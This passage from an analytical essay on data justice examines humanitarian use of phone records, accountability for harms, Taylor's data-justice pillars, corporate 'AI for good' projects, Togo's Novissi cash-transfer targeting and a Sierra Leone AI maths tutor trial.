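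The right to take part in science also requires more than the aid organisations' argument does. A subscriber is not meaningfully taking part in research if others use her records without her knowledge. If operators and agencies relied on this right, they would have reason to involve subscribers in choosing the research questions, which would partly address Taylor's complaint about who defines the benefit.

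### Who answers to the trader

In the example of the map of travel towards the border, soldiers at the new checkpoint might turn the trader back. At least four parties would have made decisions that led to this.

| Party | What it decided | To whom it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which records to use, and in what form | Shareholders and the regulator |
| Researcher | What to ask, and how to interpret the result | The operator, by contract, and a university |
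| Aid agency | Whom to show the map, and what to do with it | Donors and the host government |
| Government | Whether to allow sharing, and where to send soldiers | Courts and voters, if they have any power |

The operator, the researcher and the agency can each give a reasonable account of their part. The operator released only totals, the researcher followed the contract, and the agency had to share the map with the health ministry for the clinic to open. The soldiers' commander got a copy from a colleague. To hold anyone accountable, the trader would first have to find out that the map existed, which is unlikely when only two of 61 people asked in Wales knew about this kind of research. She would then have to show that the checkpoint was set up because of the map and not because of a rumour or a spy.

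Orange's first challenge suggests how weak formal controls could be. The company told Taylor that Ivorian regulation placed few limits on it, and that its operating licence allowed it to reuse data for "research or artistic purposes". Its marketing staff in Côte d'Ivoire said there was no need to ask the regulator. Orange says it then applied stricter standards than any law required, and its careful preparation of the data supports this. But the only binding promise to protect privacy was a non-disclosure agreement between the company and the researchers. Orange could have taken action against a researcher who broke it, but the subscribers were not parties to the agreement.

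Taylor found that researchers tended to see the ethical decisions as having been made "upstream", by the company, before they received the data. According to Jones and colleagues, some universities did carry out their own reviews, in addition to any review by the operator. *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (2024) reviewed 118 papers from the wider field, covering 149 datasets on individual movement, and found that they had not consistently followed a set of guidelines on how to govern the data or report the research.

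Linus Bengtsson, the founder of Flowminder, told Taylor that "somebody needs to make this call", since it would not always be possible to get everyone's informed consent. He is surely right about an earthquake, when an agency cannot wait for an operator to contact two million customers. The argument is weaker for a study of bus routes, where there is time to consult people and little harm in waiting. It also leaves open who should make the call. The obvious candidates are the operator, which has a commercial interest, and the government, which subscribers may have most reason to fear.

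Vayena and Tasioulas hold that companies have human rights duties even where the law does not spell them out, but they accept that the UN's principles on business and human rights are not legally enforceable. Mariarosaria Taddeo, in another paper in the same themed issue, gives a qualified defence of data philanthropy. She considers it morally ambiguous, because donated data can serve bad ends as well as good ones, but thinks it can be valuable if those involved reconcile it with individual rights. Her qualification matters because a donor normally chooses the recipient and can stop giving, and neither an aid agency nor a flooded town can complain that it received nothing. If sharing is a duty, as the humanitarian argument concludes, somebody should be able to hold the operator to it, and the trader should be able to hold the operator to the conditions that made the sharing acceptable.

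In *No place to hide?*, Taylor proposes replacing self-regulation by companies and researchers with some form of continuing arbitration. She does not work out who would appoint or pay the arbitrators. To stop a harmful use, they would also need to act before copies of the data had spread, so they would have far more power over an operator that answers queries on its own servers than over one that has already sent out the files.

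## The same questions applied to "AI for good"

A year after her two papers on phone records, Taylor proposed a more general standard in *What is data justice?* (2017). She argued that a world full of digital data needs an idea of data justice, just as the rule of law depends on an idea of justice. She defined data justice as fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated because of the data they produce. The definition also covers "AI for good", the label that companies and international bodies give to AI projects with stated social aims.

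### Three pillars

Taylor's three pillars of data justice are (in)visibility, (dis)engagement with technology and antidiscrimination. The brackets show that people may need protection both from being left out and from being included. The market trader has a claim to appear in the figures when a relief agency counts the displaced, and to stay out of them when a firm only wants to sell her something. In the 2019 interview, Taylor explained (dis)engagement with the example of a school or police force that insists on communicating through WhatsApp. She thinks public authorities should not be able to demand this, because people would have to hand data to a company to deal with the state.

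The pillars correspond closely to Taylor's complaints about phone records. (In)visibility combines the right to be seen with the right to be left alone, (dis)engagement responds to contracts nobody can realistically refuse, and antidiscrimination concerns what happens after analysts sort people into groups. But control over one's own visibility does not solve the problem of group privacy, and her later work puts much more weight on collective decisions.

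Her interviewers took the antidiscrimination pillar to include the ability to recognise and oppose bias in data, and asked how much training people would need. Taylor answered that data literacy is useful for public debate, but that governments and firms can also use it to make people responsible for markets they cannot see into.

### Advice to the European Parliament

Taylor and three colleagues from her Global Data Justice project at Tilburg University applied these ideas to AI in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), written at the request of the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The opinions are their own. They restate the third pillar as a duty on governments to protect people from harms they cannot see coming. They also argue that generally only powerful, well-funded organisations can build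 and deploy AI systems, so AI will serve the public only if the rules deliberately move power towards civil society and democratic institutions.

The study uses the phrase "public good" freely, which is surprising after the 2016 paper. It finds that the EU has yet to work out "what kind of public good data should be", and its examples of public goods include education, healthcare and the social safety net. These are not public goods in the economic sense, since a school place, for example, is both rival and excludable. They are services that a community decides everyone should have, and so part of the public's good in the moral sense. Taylor objected to letting whoever holds or wants the data decide what counts as the public's good, but evidently not to the aim of serving it.

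Lopez Solano and colleagues propose four benchmarks for judging a set of rules on data and AI:

| Benchmark | What it asks about the rules |
|---|---|
| Preserving and strengthening public infrastructures and public goods | Do the benefits go mainly to the public? |
| Inclusiveness | Do non-citizens and people abroad count, and do the rules allow for people's unequal ability to claim their rights? |
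| Contestability and accountability | Can people disagree, refuse and obtain redress? |
| Global responsibility | What do the rules encourage in other countries? |

Their example of damage to a public good comes from South Africa, which in 2012 put a technology firm, CPS, in charge of distributing welfare payments. Deceptive offers from the firm's subsidiary left many recipients destitute, and the problem was hard to fix because the system had come to depend on CPS. On contestability, they criticise the EU's draft AI Act for relying on transparency and consent to regulate software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. A job applicant who objects to the software can avoid it only by withdrawing their application.

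Their main practical advice is to choose a specific public good first, such as fair access to housing, and only then decide which tools would help. They consider data trusts (where an intermediary manages people's data) and data cooperatives (where the members manage it) useless as ends in themselves, and report that large technology firms have used such arrangements to gain control of data. They also recommend public computing infrastructure and giving municipalities, associations and interest groups a share of the oversight. Harms from AI often emerge gradually through many small complaints, which a local body may notice before an overburdened central regulator does.

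The benchmarks are less helpful when they conflict. A relief programme that lets everyone contest its methods before it starts will pay people late. Local oversight also needs staff who understand the systems, and many municipalities would struggle to hire them.

In *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) present the benchmarks as a reformulation of the 2017 framework and use them to test whether a form of governance would redistribute power. In a reply, *What role can governance play in data justice?*, Dencik (2025) calls the benchmarks ambitious but points to the open consolidation of powerful interests in the current "AI moment". This is a serious difficulty, because a good test of rules achieves little if the people who write them have no reason to use it. In their response to commentators, *Governing AI (also) means governing markets,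 institutions and people* (2025), Taylor and her co-authors took up the related question of whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete. As the title suggests, they no longer treat data as the only thing to govern.

### Social good as companies describe it

The argument over whether operators should release phone records mostly does not carry over to AI for good. A technology company that runs its own social project already has the software and often the data, and it offers the public a service. Whether its data are a club good or a public good makes little difference to the service's users.

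Companies may even ask others to share data. Google's report on its 2018 "AI for Social Good" funding competition described a lack of data as a barrier for social organisations. It encouraged data owners to consider data-sharing partnerships, and suggested that funders and policymakers could support the collection of more data.

In *Giving by Taking Away*, Magalhães and Couldry (2021) studied 18 projects that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM ran or supported. They chose projects that used data about people to help vulnerable groups, and left out conventional charity and purely environmental work. They drew on company websites, including archived versions, legal filings, academic articles and patent applications. They marked passages about social good, looked for shared assumptions, and concluded that the companies were redefining social good as datafied, probabilistic and profitable.

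Magalhães and Couldry use "datafied" to mean that the companies treat the good a project can do as dependent on how much data it can gather. Google's report acknowledged that vulnerable people may be "highly sensitive to privacy", but it did so in a passage about how hard it is to collect large amounts of data from them. Magalhães and Couldry object that the report set no concrete limits on monitoring these people and did not discuss what they might think about being monitored.

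"Probabilistic" refers to projects that act on a computer's estimate of who needs help. Facebook's software looked for posts that suggested a risk of suicide, and human reviewers checked the ones it flagged. A lower threshold for flagging posts would have caught more people in danger but sent the reviewers too many harmless posts. Facebook employees wrote that the company had substantially increased its staffing in response to this trade-off. In the Argentinian province of Salta, Microsoft worked with the government on a system to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout, and one of the system's creators reported an accuracy of almost 90%.

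Magalhães and Couldry ask what happens to the other 10%. A more basic problem is that a program can have high accuracy without identifying anyone who needs help. If one girl in 20 became pregnant, a program that always predicted "no" would be 95% accurate.

The evidence that the projects are "profitable" is more varied. All of them served as marketing. Facebook's donation button collected payment data the company could use for commercial profiling, Amazon invited developers to create socially useful apps for its Alexa assistant, and IBM reported nine pending patents from its work on social problems.

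The method is good at finding what companies want people to believe about their projects, and patents add some detail that a press release would omit. It cannot show what the projects achieved. Magalhães and Couldry accept that they could not confirm the companies' descriptions or always establish where a project had operated. A patent application shows only that a firm wanted to own an idea, which it may never have used or earned money from. Magalhães and Couldry also selected projects that relied on data, so it is unsurprising that they found social good "datafied", an objection they anticipate.

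Their argument about probability is the least convincing. They suggest Facebook could arguably have saved more lives by funding suicide hotlines, but they don't compare the two. Hotlines also miss people, and every way of finding people in need involves mistakes. To judge a computer's estimates, we have to know how many people the alternative would have missed.

### Choosing whom to pay in Togo

Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, provides such a comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic its government launched Novissi, one of the first cash-transfer programmes to operate entirely through digital technology. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, describe how it chose whom to pay in rural areas:

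1. The government limited payments to the 200 poorest cantons, which are roughly the size of counties.
2. People with a SIM card and a voter ID registered in one of those cantons applied through a text menu that works on the most basic phones.
3. Machine-learning software, which finds patterns in examples, used phone records to estimate how poor each applicant was.
4. Applicants who qualified received money on their phones immediately, and the others got a text message saying they were not eligible at this time.

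This was poverty mapping applied to individual applicants. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, measured how often the software wrongly passed over poor people. It made 4 to 21% fewer of these exclusion errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35% more than methods that use a full register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have.

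These results favour using phone records in an emergency and building a register afterwards. They also support Taylor's point that the records leave out some of the people who most need help. A 2018–2019 survey found that 50% of individuals in rural Togo owned a mobile phone, although 77% of households had one. Someone who borrows a relative's phone may have a SIM card but leave too few records for the software to assess her accurately.

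Kahn and colleagues also asked villagers about privacy, which Taylor could not do by observing policy events. The researchers knew of only one earlier study that had asked members of the public about such uses of phone records, the one in Wales. In early pilots, some people thought the records included what callers said, so the researchers made picture cards to explain what operators store. Between February and April 2023, they interviewed 32 people in three villages. Of these, 15 had received Novissi money, 13 had registered without receiving any, and four had not registered.

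Everyone discussed what they would want to keep private in general, and 15 people went on to discuss phone records. The researchers did not suggest any of these themes:

| Theme | In general (of 32) | Phone records (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 14 | 4 |
| Other people's jealousy | 9 | 6 |
| Losing control of their own affairs, especially money | 6 | 11 |
| Less worried about distant bodies, such as the government, than about people nearby | 7 | 11 |

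One woman had gone three days without food for her family and told only her brother-in-law. She said she would not be ashamed if the government knew, "because they are not here". Another hid her earnings from her husband, who she said would drink the money and beat her. Only one man, aged 60, described the kind of surveillance that worries Taylor, saying that someone with a phone has "nowhere to hide".

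The researchers then read four invented scenarios to 13 of the villagers. All 13 opposed the government using phone records to force poor people to work or to punish those who did not practise a religion. They accepted the government using the records to give cash to the poorest, or to announce a new programme when people were not at worship. But ten doubted that the records would always give the right answer. One woman pointed out that the money in a person's mobile account may belong to someone else.

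The interviews show that outsiders had missed some serious dangers closer to home, but this doesn't make the concerns of critics such as Taylor irrelevant to poor people. The villagers judged each scenario as the researchers described it, and nobody asked them how likely it was. They rejected some uses, and a payment programme could still lead to one of those through function creep.

Participants' trust in the government may also partly reflect how the interviews took place. Local officials helped to recruit them, many conversations happened in public, and people often thought at first that the researchers worked with Novissi. Two of the researchers, Aiken and Blumenstock, had also co-written the study of the software's accuracy. The answers still have some value, but these are reasons not to treat them as an endorsement of the programme.

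The interviews also complicate the advice to the European Parliament. Lopez Solano and colleagues want communities to have more power over data, but this could mean that a village elder holds the phone records, and many participants wanted to hide their finances from people like that. Kahn and colleagues suggest storing data locally while strictly limiting who in the community can see it, and setting dates after which nobody may keep or use it.

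Novissi gave money to poor people, so a critic has to explain why a family should have gone without while the government built a register. A defender has to answer a poor applicant whom the software rejected, and who couldn't contest the decision without knowing what in her phone use had made her look better off. People did choose to register, a choice Orange's subscribers didn't have, but Lopez Solano and colleagues distinguish between agreeing to a measure because you support it and agreeing because you need what it offers. A hungry applicant could easily have had both reasons.

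### A maths tutor in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, evaluated one of its own projects in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026). It reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. Taylor's 2016 paper is about phone records, so applying its questions to a maths tutor goes beyond her argument there. But it is still worth asking who sets the project's aim, who can refuse, and who is responsible for errors.

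Few parents would object to better maths, and the aim was much clearer than the "fuzzy objective" of Orange's first challenge, but it is harder to say whose good it served. Suppose the stronger half of a class gained 0.40 standard deviations and the weaker half 0.12. Both halves would have learned more, and the average gain would be 0.26, but the gap between them would have grown by 0.28. A ministry that wants more engineers might welcome this. One that wants every child to be numerate might prefer a smaller average gain that went mainly to the weaker half. A company can measure both the average gain and the gap, but it has no special authority to decide which matters more.

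A pupil can't easily refuse a lesson that the whole class is taking, but schools make children do many things, and parents can usually complain about a lesson more easily than a phone user can about an analysis she has never heard of. The data that a tutor could collect is a stronger reason to want a right of refusal. Magalhães and Couldry describe a complaint by New Mexico's attorney general that Google's free school software had gathered children's locations, searches and contacts without their parents' consent. Google called the claims "factually wrong". The case concerned different software, so it is not evidence about Sierra Leone, but it shows why a school should find out before lessons start what data the company will keep.

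If the tutor explains fractions badly, a teacher in the room can notice and correct it, whereas a rejected Novissi applicant had only a text message. It is less clear who would answer for problems after a trial, when schools might have reorganised their teaching around a product whose price and features the company controls. South Africa's welfare payments showed how hard it is to correct a private supplier once a public service depends on it. A ministry has the most bargaining power before it adopts the tutor nationally, when it can still insist on terms for price, data and notice of withdrawal.
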